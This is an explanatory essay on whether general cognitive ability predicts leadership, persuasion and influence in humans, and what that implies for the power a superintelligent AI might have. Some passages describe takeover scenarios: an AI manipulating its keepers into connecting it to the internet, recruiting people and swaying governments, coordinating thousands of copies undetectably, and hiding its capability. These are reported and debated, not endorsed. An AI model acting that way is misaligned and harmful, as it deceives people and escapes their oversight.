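# Whether General Cognitive Ability Predicts Persuasion and Social Influence in Humans

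## What intelligence tests measure and what counts as influence

Psychologists have given people mental tests for more than a century, and for much of that time they have compared the scores with how the same people do at school, at work and socially. In research on social influence, they study whether people who score well are also better at leading groups, bargaining, changing minds and reading faces. They usually find a positive relation, though often a weak one, and some report that it flattens or even reverses among the very intelligent.

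These findings also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that an AI system much more intelligent than any person would have great power over people. Sceptics answer that intelligence gives people little power over one another, so there is no reason to expect it to give a machine much more. Whether this argument holds depends partly on what the tests measure, how researchers express a weak relation in numbers, and which of several quite different outcomes they mean by influence.

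### General cognitive ability

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Mental tests show the same pattern. People with large vocabularies tend to do better than average at arithmetic, puzzles with abstract shapes and repeating long strings of digits. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he named g and which is also called general cognitive ability, contributes to performance on all of them. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, or differences between people, in intelligence test scores. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

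The general factor does not depend much on which tests a psychologist picks. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people takes two different and varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly. What produces the factor is still unknown. Most psychologists treat it as a real attribute of a person that causes good or bad performance across tests. A rival view is that it only summarises how scores cluster, as a price index summarises prices without causing them to rise. The disagreement matters little for predicting how one person will do compared with another, but it matters more for minds unlike ours, because a summary of how human abilities cluster need not describe abilities that developed in some other way. Similarly, the philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that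 a machine's excellent performance on an IQ test does not justify assuming it has broad capacities outside the test.

### IQ scores as ranks

An IQ score estimates general cognitive ability from a person's rank among people of the same age. The test's publisher first gives the test to a large, representative sample under fixed conditions, which OpenStax's textbook chapter *Measures of intelligence* describes as norming and standardising. The publisher then uses this sample to rank each raw score and converts the rank into a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, or 16 on some older tests. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130.

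Publishers therefore build the bell shape into the scores. The encyclopedia article *IQ classification* quotes the most conservative view, that an IQ of 130 means only that someone's score lies in the top 2.5 per cent for their age. The ten points from 100 to 110 may not represent as much extra ability as the ten from 150 to 160, and a person with an IQ of 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of a person at 100. Average raw scores rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade through much of the twentieth century, and publishers reset the mean to 100 each time they norm a new edition.

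The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used adult test of its generation, gives no score above 160. Its publisher normed it on 2,200 people, while RIOT IQ's *What does an IQ of 160 mean*, a page by a test vendor, puts the rarity of a 160 at 1 in 31,574. The expected number of people at that level in the whole sample is therefore 0.07, so the upper end of the scale rests on the assumed shape of the score distribution. The extended norms for the Wechsler test for children reach 210, according to Encyclopedia.pub, because the publisher added a group of high-ability children to the sample and extended the distribution statistically.

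Even a perfect test could not measure IQ without limit, because an IQ score is a rank within a population. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. On the bell curve, an IQ of 300 would belong to one person in about 10<sup>40</sup>, far more people than have ever lived, and the score would not show what that person could do. An IQ of 1,000 for an AI system has no defined meaning for the same reason. Anyone who claims that a machine could be far more intelligent than a human must mean something other than a higher IQ, such as much better performance over a wide range of tasks.

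### Correlation and what a small one amounts to

Almost every result in this field is a correlation, written r, which is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together in a straight line. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain in *Common language effect size for correlations* that r is calculated by expressing each score as its distance from the average in standard deviations, multiplying each person's two distances together, and averaging the products. If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, and many psychologists still use his labels.

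Because r measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, it can miss other relationships. If an outcome rose with IQ up to a peak and then fell (an inverted-U relation), r could be near zero even though the outcome depended heavily on IQ.

*Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 independent samples, found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after a further correction that the next part explains. Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is about 4 per cent at 0.21 and 7 per cent at 0.27.

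A more intuitive measure comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two people at random. What is the chance that the one with the higher IQ also has the higher outcome? If both traits follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Each pair of people is a point on a graph, with the difference in their IQs on one axis and the part of their difference in outcome that is unrelated to IQ on the other. If both follow bell curves and are in standard units, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The cases where the first person has the higher IQ fill half the circle, or 180 degrees. If IQ made no difference, the first person would also have the higher outcome in 90 of those degrees. A correlation of r tilts the line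 between higher and lower outcomes by an angle whose sine is r. At r = 0.21 the tilt is 12 degrees, so the first person has the higher outcome in 102 degrees of 180, or about 57 per cent of cases. At r = 0.27 the tilt is nearly 16 degrees and the chance is about 59 per cent.

A coin toss would give 50. For comparison, the table also includes two familiar relations that Liu and colleagues use as examples, one between the heights of fathers and sons and one between Americans' scores on a college admission test (the ACT) and a military aptitude test (the ASVAB).

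| Relation | r | Variance explained | Chance that the higher on one is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Intelligence and leadership | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Intelligence and leadership, further corrected | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Father's height and son's height | 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| ACT and ASVAB scores | 0.77 | 59% | 78% |

Liu and colleagues show that the same percentage is also the chance that someone above average on one trait is above average on the other. For example, the son of a man taller than average has a 63 per cent chance of being taller than average himself.

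Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average, and many pairs differ by far less, which pulls the percentage towards 50. Even with a weak correlation, the advantage can be fair-sized when two people are far apart in IQ. At r = 0.21, and on the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 62 per cent chance of outdoing a person at 100 and a 73 per cent chance of outdoing a person at 70.

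### Corrected correlations

The raw correlation in a study is usually smaller than the relation the researcher wants to know about. One cause is unreliable measurement. In a norming study for one children's test, the same pupil scored 125 on that test, 110 on a second and 105 on a third. Measures of social success are often less reliable still, and two supervisors who rate the same worker may disagree widely. Random error of this kind shrinks r towards zero. Another cause is range restriction, which means that a sample varies less than the population on the trait being studied. If a company hires only clever applicants, its employees will differ less in intelligence than people in general, which lowers the correlation between intelligence and other measures.

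Psychologists have formulas that correct for both effects. Suppose, to take invented but plausible numbers, that a study finds a correlation of 0.25 between workers' IQs and their supervisors' ratings, and that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.5. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.5 gives 0.35, an estimate of the correlation if the ratings were perfectly reliable. Suppose also that the workers' IQs have a standard deviation of 10, while the population's is 15. The ratio of the population's standard deviation to the workers', u, is 1.5, and the usual correction, ur/√(1 + (u² − 1)r²), raises 0.35 to 0.49. Together the two corrections almost double the original correlation, and both depend on numbers other than that correlation.

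Something very similar happened in research on job performance. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, report that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ tests and performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's corrections then doubled these to about 0.5, the figure that textbooks and reviews then cited. Richardson and Norgate accept that the method was a major advance, though they quote another critic who called the corrections the "psychometric equivalent of alchemy". They object to the data used in the corrections. Only a minority of the original studies reported how reliable their ratings were, many reports were unpublished, and supervisors' opinions depend on a worker's height, looks and ethnicity as well as the work.

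The complaint about bias seems the most serious for the study of influence. Correcting for unreliability adjusts for random error but not for a prejudice that raters share. If supervisors give higher marks to people who merely seem clever, the correction enlarges that effect along with any real one. A corrected correlation is still the better estimate of what the trait itself does, because a rater's carelessness does not limit the effect of intelligence. But it is only as good as the reliabilities and score spreads used to calculate it, so the raw figure belongs beside it wherever the source gives both. The 0.21 for leadership is already corrected for unreliable measures, and correcting for range restriction raises it to 0.27.

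### Six outcomes that go by the name of influence

Researchers have studied at least six kinds of social success and measure each differently. Leader emergence means that a group picks someone as its leader or comes to treat them as one. A typical study gives strangers a joint task and then asks them who led. Leader effectiveness is how well a leader does the job, based on raters' judgments or the group's measured results. Holding high office, as a chief executive or head of government does, follows decades of selection in which schooling, family, money and ambition all play a part.

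A negotiator can gain by value creating, which enlarges the total for both sides, or by value claiming, which takes a larger share of the total. Changing someone's mind is the outcome closest to what most people mean by persuasion. Researchers measure it by the persuasive effect, the change in attitude or behaviour that a message causes compared with a control group that did not receive it. Reading people is a skill that might help with all the other outcomes but does not influence anyone by itself. Psychologists test it as emotion recognition ability, a person's accuracy at naming other people's emotions from face, voice and posture.

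A correlation between intelligence and one of these outcomes is poor evidence about another, partly because the outcomes depend on different things. Leader emergence depends on who seems capable to the group, and *Intelligence and leadership* found that leadership correlated more strongly with perceived intelligence, meaning how intelligent other people think someone is, than with test scores. People reach high office through a long selection process, so a high average IQ among office-holders might reflect the degrees they needed to get there and be weak evidence of their influence over other people. In negotiation, one side claims value at the other's expense, so the abilities of two clever negotiators may cancel out, while value creating can improve with the ability of both. A persuader has to overcome whatever the listener already believes.

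General cognitive ability can correlate differently with two measures of the same people's success. In a study of salespeople that Richardson and Norgate cite, it correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.04 with actual sales. The ratings alone would have suggested that intelligence helps considerably in selling.

### The inference from people to machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, counts social manipulation among the abilities that a far more intelligent AI system could develop and use to gain control. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* sets beside his argument an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The human correlations offer a way to put numbers behind such a doubt. Written out, the reasoning has three premises:

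1. Among people, large differences in general cognitive ability go with only small differences in influence over others.
2. These small differences show how much influence additional intelligence gives.
3. The relation found among people continues to hold for a being far more intelligent than any of them.

From these it would follow that such a being would have only a little more power over people than a clever human has.

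Some people infer from the weak correlations in humans that even a very large gain in intelligence would add little influence, because influence comes mostly from other things. Others reject this inference because they think all humans sit close together on a much longer scale of intelligence, so weak correlations within that narrow range give no reason to expect weak effects far above it. A third group thinks the human data cannot settle the question either way, and that answering it requires measuring how much influence more capable systems have.

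## Three views on whether intelligence gives power over people

Much of the disagreement about whether intelligence gives power over people comes from two meanings of the word "intelligence". The narrow meaning is the trait that IQ tests estimate, on which a physicist usually outscores a politician. The broad meaning is everything a human brain can do that a chimpanzee's brain cannot, which includes talking a stranger into a deal as well as solving an equation. Writers who expect a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, to have great power over humans mostly use the broad meaning, while sceptics mostly draw on evidence about the narrow one.

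### Greater intelligence brings greater power over people

Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends more on what humans decide than on anything gorillas do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses this comparison to argue that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. He attributes human dominance to a slightly better brain, with a few capabilities that other animals lack. He says these let people pass on knowledge more efficiently, so each generation could add to what the last one knew, until they could build spacecraft and hydrogen bombs.

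The comparison with apes spans a much larger gap in ability than any study of people can. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and almost every adult, whatever their IQ, can hold a conversation and sign a contract, which no chimpanzee can. Bostrom also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who says that people form their ideas of "smart" and "stupid" by comparing humans with one another. Yudkowsky thinks the differences among humans are trivial beside the difference between any human and a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be smart in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle.

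If that is right, weak correlations among people are not surprising. If every car in a study had between 99 and 101 horsepower, the study would find very little link between power and speed, because drivers and tyres would account for most of the differences. That result would not show that a car with 1,000 horsepower would be no faster.

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky objects to separating intelligence from social skill. He thinks the word "intelligence" makes people picture a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date or a professor who could not survive outside a university. They then say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain", in his words. His own example of intelligence is an ordinary human compared with other animals. People also tell him that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI system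 would get money. He answers that humans invented guns and money, and that money only works because people keep believing in it.

In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence suggests that humans evolved intelligence through a need to model one another, which helped them plan together. This would put social skill close to the core of human intelligence. Lawrence is a critic of Bostrom, but this idea fits Yudkowsky's claim well.

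Bostrom uses the term "social manipulation" for rhetoric, persuasion and modelling people's psychology. A machine skilled enough at this could talk its keepers into connecting it to the internet, recruit people to act for it in the physical world, and persuade governments to adopt a course of action. *Superintelligence 8* points out that Bostrom counts such an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

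He also warns against imagining a superintelligence as a very clever but awkward person. An early system might well be good at mathematics and programming and poor with people, but if it were also good at improving AI systems, it could build the social skills it lacked. This is his answer to the objection that brilliant physicists rarely run countries, since physicists cannot redesign their own brains to improve their social skills.

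Psychologists who study general cognitive ability support one part of this case, that the trait is useful almost everywhere. In 1994 Linda Gottfredson published a statement, signed by about fifty researchers, in which they described intelligence as a very general capability for reasoning, planning and learning from experience, not only book learning. She later argued that intelligence helps more as tasks become more complex. Schmidt and Hunter concluded that general cognitive ability predicts performance in nearly every job, mainly because it helps people learn the work, though their corrected figures for job performance remain in dispute. Working out what another person believes and wants is also a complex task, so by the same reasoning intelligence should help there. These researchers were writing about people, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the idea to machines.

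Yudkowsky also has an explanation for why many people resist the conclusion. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he calls intelligence the most unfair of the cards people are dealt, more unfair than wealth or health. He thinks that saying other things matter more is a way to avoid facing that unfairness, and that clever people are as tempted to do it as anyone else. This could explain why the sceptical view would be popular even if it were false, but it is not evidence that the view is false.

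A more recent version of the case relies on numbers as well as ability. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued that intelligence and power are different. A reader replied that developers can run as many copies of an AI model as they have computers for. Among humans, one person may understand physics and another crowds, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. The reader argued that an AI system with the right training could combine a great physicist's grasp of theory with a successful politician's feel for people. Thousands of nearly identical copies could then pursue the same goals together, in ways humans might find hard to prevent or even detect.

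Some people expect AI to become superhumanly persuasive, but not because of general intelligence. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. On this view, a machine could have unusual influence over people while still lacking much of the broad ability that Bostrom describes.

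### Intelligence buys little influence

Patel concluded that a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, simply defines it as power. Someone pointed out to him that by this definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed closely by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel added that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly do not have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, although he gives no figures.

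Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful, he argues, because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, and greater intelligence would not give anyone else that authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about the link between intelligence and power, because their designers left out almost everything except strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI system could seek power, and that whatever skills Trump has could exist in a digital mind. But companies are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks gives them much power.

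Patel thinks intelligence matters a great deal to whole societies. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income but strongly correlated with how well nations do. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat others through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI system to outwit everyone.

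If power rests on trust, being very clever could be a handicap. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum essay, argues that voters often do not want a brilliant schemer as their leader, because they can more easily check that someone with plain and familiar virtues will serve their interests. Leadership psychologists reached related conclusions much earlier. Cecil Gibb argued that groups prefer leaders who are not too far above them in intelligence. Fred Fiedler argued that a leader's intelligence improves a group's work only in some conditions, and helps little when the leader is under stress.

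Sceptics also dispute the comparison with apes. Ernest Davis, in the objection that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, accepts that a small increase in brain size and complexity came before humanity's rise to power, but points out that a much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

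The elephant example makes it doubtful that brains alone explain human dominance, and many sceptics attribute most of it to culture. A participant in the same reading group observed that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but far less powerful, and that human power grew as societies accumulated knowledge and tools. Another replied that those people had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The researcher Katja Grace used the cultural explanation in a 2022 essay on the weaknesses of the case for AI risk. She argued that if humans owe their success to groups that share what they know, a machine could surpass one person's intelligence without surpassing what makes humans powerful. Lawrence similarly finds it hard to separate individual from collective intelligence, since in his account each developed because of the other.

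In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that circumstances limit what people with exceptionally high IQs achieve, and that a machine would run into the same limit. He accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 is much more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70, but he saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is likely to have more impact than someone with an IQ of 130. He also noted that most people with exceptional scores live ordinary lives.

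The person being influenced can also limit what intelligence achieves. In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could predict the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but his far greater intelligence would not help if the cat did not want to go in. Supporters of Yudkowsky's view can reply that a human is still far better than another cat at getting a cat into a carrier. Cegłowski's argument is strongest when the less intelligent party can simply refuse.

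The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and reject the scale on which a superintelligence would sit far above humans. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but technology has made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can still prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

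In chess, humans are slow and make many mistakes, so a machine has a lot of room to beat them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks leave so much room. In many others, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and humans are already close to that limit. Their examples are forecasting events such as elections and persuading people. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as running out of patience.

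The reference to self-interest narrows the prediction considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers often test persuasion when listeners have little or nothing to lose by agreeing. In one set of tests, some people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in such tests doesn't necessarily mean an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

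Critics have attacked both the prediction and the reasoning behind it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the two men's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters respond to what they describe as the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

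The sceptics still hold most of these positions in 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter to defend their framework against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but worries more about its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that people could misuse AI, and that an attacker does not have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt it. With several colleagues, they also wrote that there is growing evidence that AI agents can work largely by themselves for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". How independently machines can work affects how much power they could gain, but these remarks are not direct evidence about machines' influence over people.

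### Human correlations are the wrong evidence either way

A weak correlation between IQ and influence shows that ranking people by IQ would give a quite different order from ranking them by influence. Some people think it shows only this, and that even a strong correlation would not show how much influence a mind would gain if its abilities grew far beyond the human range.

Their main reason is that machines differ from humans in ways that humans do not differ from one another. Studies of leadership compare people who all have bodies and reputations, and who all talk to a limited number of others each day. An AI system can hold conversations with a million people at once and draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also cannot shake hands, stand for election or count on the trust that people give to a neighbour. No study of humans can measure the effect of these differences,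 because no human has them. The human figure could therefore be much too low or much too high for machines.

People on both sides of the debate accept parts of this reasoning. Bostrom accepts that even an IQ score in the thousands would not show what a machine could do. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly deny that different species, or humans and machines, can be placed on one scale of intelligence.

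Anyone who takes this view has to judge a machine's influence by what the machine does. Experiments can only show the influence of existing systems, so this view supports only cautious claims about future ones.

### Where the views part

The views disagree least about the size of the correlations. Patel's argument requires small ones, at least for power, and the figure of 0.21 for leadership is consistent with it. Yudkowsky can accept small correlations because he thinks humans differ little from one another. Large correlations would damage Patel's case much more than Yudkowsky's. If intelligence made no difference to persuasion or bargaining, even between people with very different IQs, Yudkowsky could still say that charisma comes from the brain, but he would have to admit that IQ tests do not measure the brain functions that produce it.

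The three views disagree more sharply about what happens at high IQ. Chollet's argument depends on the advantage levelling off somewhere around 130, and Gibb's suggests that it may even reverse when a leader is too far above the group. Both arguments would be weaker if the advantage kept growing up to the highest measurable scores. A reversal would be hard to reconcile with the idea that more intelligence always brings more power, unless it came from how groups treat unusually clever people and a machine could avoid that treatment, for example by hiding how capable it is.

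The comparison with apes matters most for whether any of this applies beyond humans. Bostrom and Davis disagree about whether humans gained power over apes through individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge. If individual intelligence was the main cause, a machine far more intelligent than humans could gain power over them in the same way. If shared knowledge was the main cause, whether a machine could do so depends on what it can learn from human culture, and today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The cultural explanation therefore helps the sceptics less than it may seem to.

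The last point is what AI systems already show. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the result stated in its title. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and so not a neutral observer, wrote in *Import AI 462* (2026) that the experiments showed AI could "decisively" out-persuade humans. The experiments dealt with opinions on policy and donations to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned people acting against their own interests, and they had already said that giving to charity was a poor test of it. A better test would ask people to give up something they clearly wanted to keep, but researchers could not ethically make the stakes very high.

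## Intelligence and leadership in groups and workplaces

In 1986, Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.50. With a correlation that strong, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more likely leader two times out of three. Later researchers, using many more studies, found a correlation about half as strong.

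Most leadership researchers stopped taking traits seriously after reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 found no trait that consistently set leaders apart from other people. Lord and his colleagues pointed out that both reviews dealt only with leader emergence in groups that had no formal leader, although many later writers cited them as evidence about leader effectiveness. Lord's team then combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis and found that groups did tend to see their more intelligent members as leaders.

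### Why the estimate fell

The figure of 0.50 was based on only 18 correlations, so two or three unusually high results can shift the average a good deal. *Intelligence and leadership*, published by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies in 2004, covered 151 samples and 40,652 people. The average raw correlation was 0.17, and the corrected figures were the 0.21 and 0.27 given earlier.

Correcting for range restriction raises the correlation from 0.21 to 0.27. By the formula given earlier, this amounts to assuming that the participants' IQs had a standard deviation of about 11.5 instead of 15. That is plausible for samples of students and managers, but researchers have since disputed how large this kind of correction should be for job performance. Readers who distrust it can use 0.21.

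Differences in what each team counted as leadership could explain part of the gap between 0.50 and 0.27, but cannot be the main reason for it. Lord's team looked only at who came to be seen as a leader, while Judge's team also looked at how well leaders did. When Judge's team reported the first measure separately, its correlation with test scores was still only 0.25 after all corrections.

The larger pool of studies probably explains more. It included unpublished work, in which the corrected correlation averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 in published studies. Clear relations are easier to publish than weak ones, so a review of journal articles alone would overstate the link. Some researchers who find no relation never write up the result, so even 0.27 may be slightly too high.

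Judge's team also broke the overall figure down. The table gives their corrected correlations, with the last column calculated by Dunlap's formula.

| What the studies compared | Corrected r | Chance that the person higher on one is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and leader emergence | 0.25 | 58% |
| Test scores and rated effectiveness | 0.17 | 55% |
| Test scores and objective effectiveness | 0.33 | 61% |
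| Perceived intelligence and leader emergence | 0.65 | 73% |
| Intelligence and leadership, leader under low stress | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intelligence and leadership, leader under high stress | -0.04 | 49% |
| Intelligence and leadership, directive leader | 0.27 | 59% |
| Intelligence and leadership, non-directive leader | -0.09 | 47% |

Leaders' intelligence correlated 0.33 with objective effectiveness, meaning the group's measured results, and 0.17 with other people's ratings of the leader. Among the salespeople mentioned earlier, by contrast, intelligence correlated with good ratings but hardly at all with sales. The leadership result is therefore evidence against the idea that intelligent leaders merely impress their raters. But the 0.33 figure comes from only 14 studies, and the difference between the two correlations may well be due to chance. Judge's team concluded that intelligence correlated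 equally well with objective measures and with people's judgments.

### Being intelligent and seeming intelligent

The highest number in the table, 0.65 for perceived intelligence, comes from only nine studies. According to a University of Florida press release on the research, *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), nearly 95 per cent of the studies Judge's team collected used written tests, and a few asked people how smart they felt the leader was.

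One explanation is that people expect leaders to have certain traits, including intelligence, and treat whoever best fits those expectations as the leader. Psychologists call this implicit leadership theory, and Judge's team took the gap between 0.65 and 0.25 as support for it. On this account, intelligence helps people become leaders mostly because others notice it, or think they do.

As a rough calculation, suppose that intelligence helped people emerge as leaders only by making them look intelligent. Looking intelligent correlates with emergence at 0.65, so the correlation between test scores and emergence would be 0.65 times the correlation between being and looking intelligent. For the result to be 0.25, being and looking intelligent would have to correlate at about 0.38. Groups could therefore choose the person who seems cleverest quite consistently and still end up with leaders only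 a little cleverer than average.

Being seen as a leader could also make someone seem more intelligent. If group members rate each other's leadership and intelligence after working together, they already know who led. Those who believe that leaders are intelligent will rate the leader as intelligent, even if the leader said nothing clever. The two ratings would then correlate strongly even if neither real nor apparent intelligence had affected who became leader. Researchers could avoid this problem by having strangers rate each member's intelligence before the group meets, or from recordings that do not reveal who ended up in charge.

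Under both explanations, the ability that IQ tests measure is only loosely related to the impression of intelligence associated with leadership. If seeming intelligent causes people to follow someone, a person or machine unusually good at seeming intelligent could gain more influence than its test scores would suggest. But the 0.65 figure is not evidence for this if the ratings only reflect who already leads.

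### When a leader's intelligence helps

The rows on stress and directiveness show tests of Fiedler's claim that a leader's intelligence helps a group only in some conditions. In his cognitive resource theory, intelligent leaders help by making better plans and decisions. Heavy stress, for example from a hostile boss, leaves a leader with less attention for the task, so the extra intelligence does not help the group. The leader also has to communicate the plans. Directive leaders do this by telling people what to do, while leaders who leave decisions to the group may not share a good idea.

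The results of Judge, Colbert and Ilies match both predictions. Intelligence correlated with leadership at 0.33 under low stress, but the correlation disappeared under high stress. The correlation was 0.27 for directive leaders and slightly negative for non-directive ones. The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, because these comparisons rest on fewer studies than the overall figure and stressful leadership jobs may differ from calm ones in other ways.

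The pattern still matters for interpreting the average correlation of 0.27, which could mean that intelligence helps leaders a little in every situation, or that it helps a fair amount in some situations and not at all in others. If stress is what prevents intelligence from helping, the limit comes from human attention, and a mind that pressure did not distract might not have it. Fiedler's point about directiveness would apply to any adviser whose group does not listen, however intelligent the adviser is.

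An average over all levels of intelligence could hide differences between those levels, and some researchers report that the relation between intelligence and leadership bends downwards among the most intelligent leaders.

### Intelligence beside personality

A similar, earlier review by Judge, *Personality and leadership* (2002), covered the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Extraversion correlated with leadership at 0.31 and was the most consistent correlate of the five across settings, for both leader emergence and effectiveness. The best weighted combination of all five traits correlated with leadership at 0.48.

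The five personality traits together correlate with leadership at 0.48, which accounts for 23 per cent of the variance, against 7 per cent for intelligence at 0.27. This comparison favours personality because it sets five traits against one. Extraversion alone is barely ahead of intelligence. If two people are picked at random, the more extraverted one ranks higher on leadership only about one time in a hundred more often than the more intelligent one does. Extraversion has a clearer lead if researchers use the figure for intelligence before the correction for range restriction, 0.21. In the press release, Judge said that Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, though different in other ways, were both charismatic partly because both were extroverts.

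Traits also overlap, so adding up separate correlations can count the same advantage twice. Earlier meta-analyses had not compared intelligence, personality and gender together. *Trait and behavioral theories of leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) tested these traits together, alongside leaders' behaviour, such as organising the work, showing concern for followers or inspiring them. It measured success by the leader's effectiveness, the group's performance, and followers' satisfaction with their jobs and with the leader. Including behaviour makes sense because a leader's intelligence can affect a group only through something the leader says or does.

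*Great man or great myth*, another meta-analysis from 2011, found that the strength of the link between leaders' individual characteristics and their effectiveness varied with the leader's level in the organisation, the type of organisation and how researchers measured the characteristics and the results. A single correlation for "leadership" therefore averages over jobs as different as supervising a shift and running a company. Researchers including Javalagi and colleagues (2024) have continued to find that personality and cognitive ability correlate positively with managers' performance.

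### Talking and emerging as a leader

Extraverts talk more, and how much people talk is a better predictor of who becomes a leader than intelligence or personality. The babble hypothesis is that talking a lot is enough to become a leader, whatever the quality of what is said. *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), a research summary from Louisiana State University, calls the link between talking most and being seen as the leader well established.

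It is hard to work out why people who talk more tend to be seen as leaders. People may follow someone because that person talks a lot, but they may also let someone talk because they already see that person as the leader. A trait such as intelligence or confidence could also lead someone both to talk more and to be seen as a leader. Some earlier studies let groups interact naturally but did not always measure such traits.

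Neil MacLaren and colleagues addressed these problems in *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020). They found that speaking time still had a direct effect on leader emergence after they accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and the possibility that speaking time was itself a result of something else in the group. In a summary of the research, *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2021), MacLaren reported that speaking time was far more strongly associated with emergence than any of the personnel tests, including the test of cognitive ability. Gender had the second-strongest association, though it was much weaker. Men received higher leadership ratings than women even after the researchers allowed for men's tendency to speak more.

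Speaking time may also help to explain the high correlation for perceived intelligence. Someone who talks for much of a meeting gives the others more chances to form an impression of them, and may seem both clever and in charge. MacLaren gives the example of a chair who talks a great deal for good reasons, such as opening the meeting, summing up what has happened so far, asking questions and setting the next tasks. He adds that enough unhelpful talk can also create an impression of good leadership.

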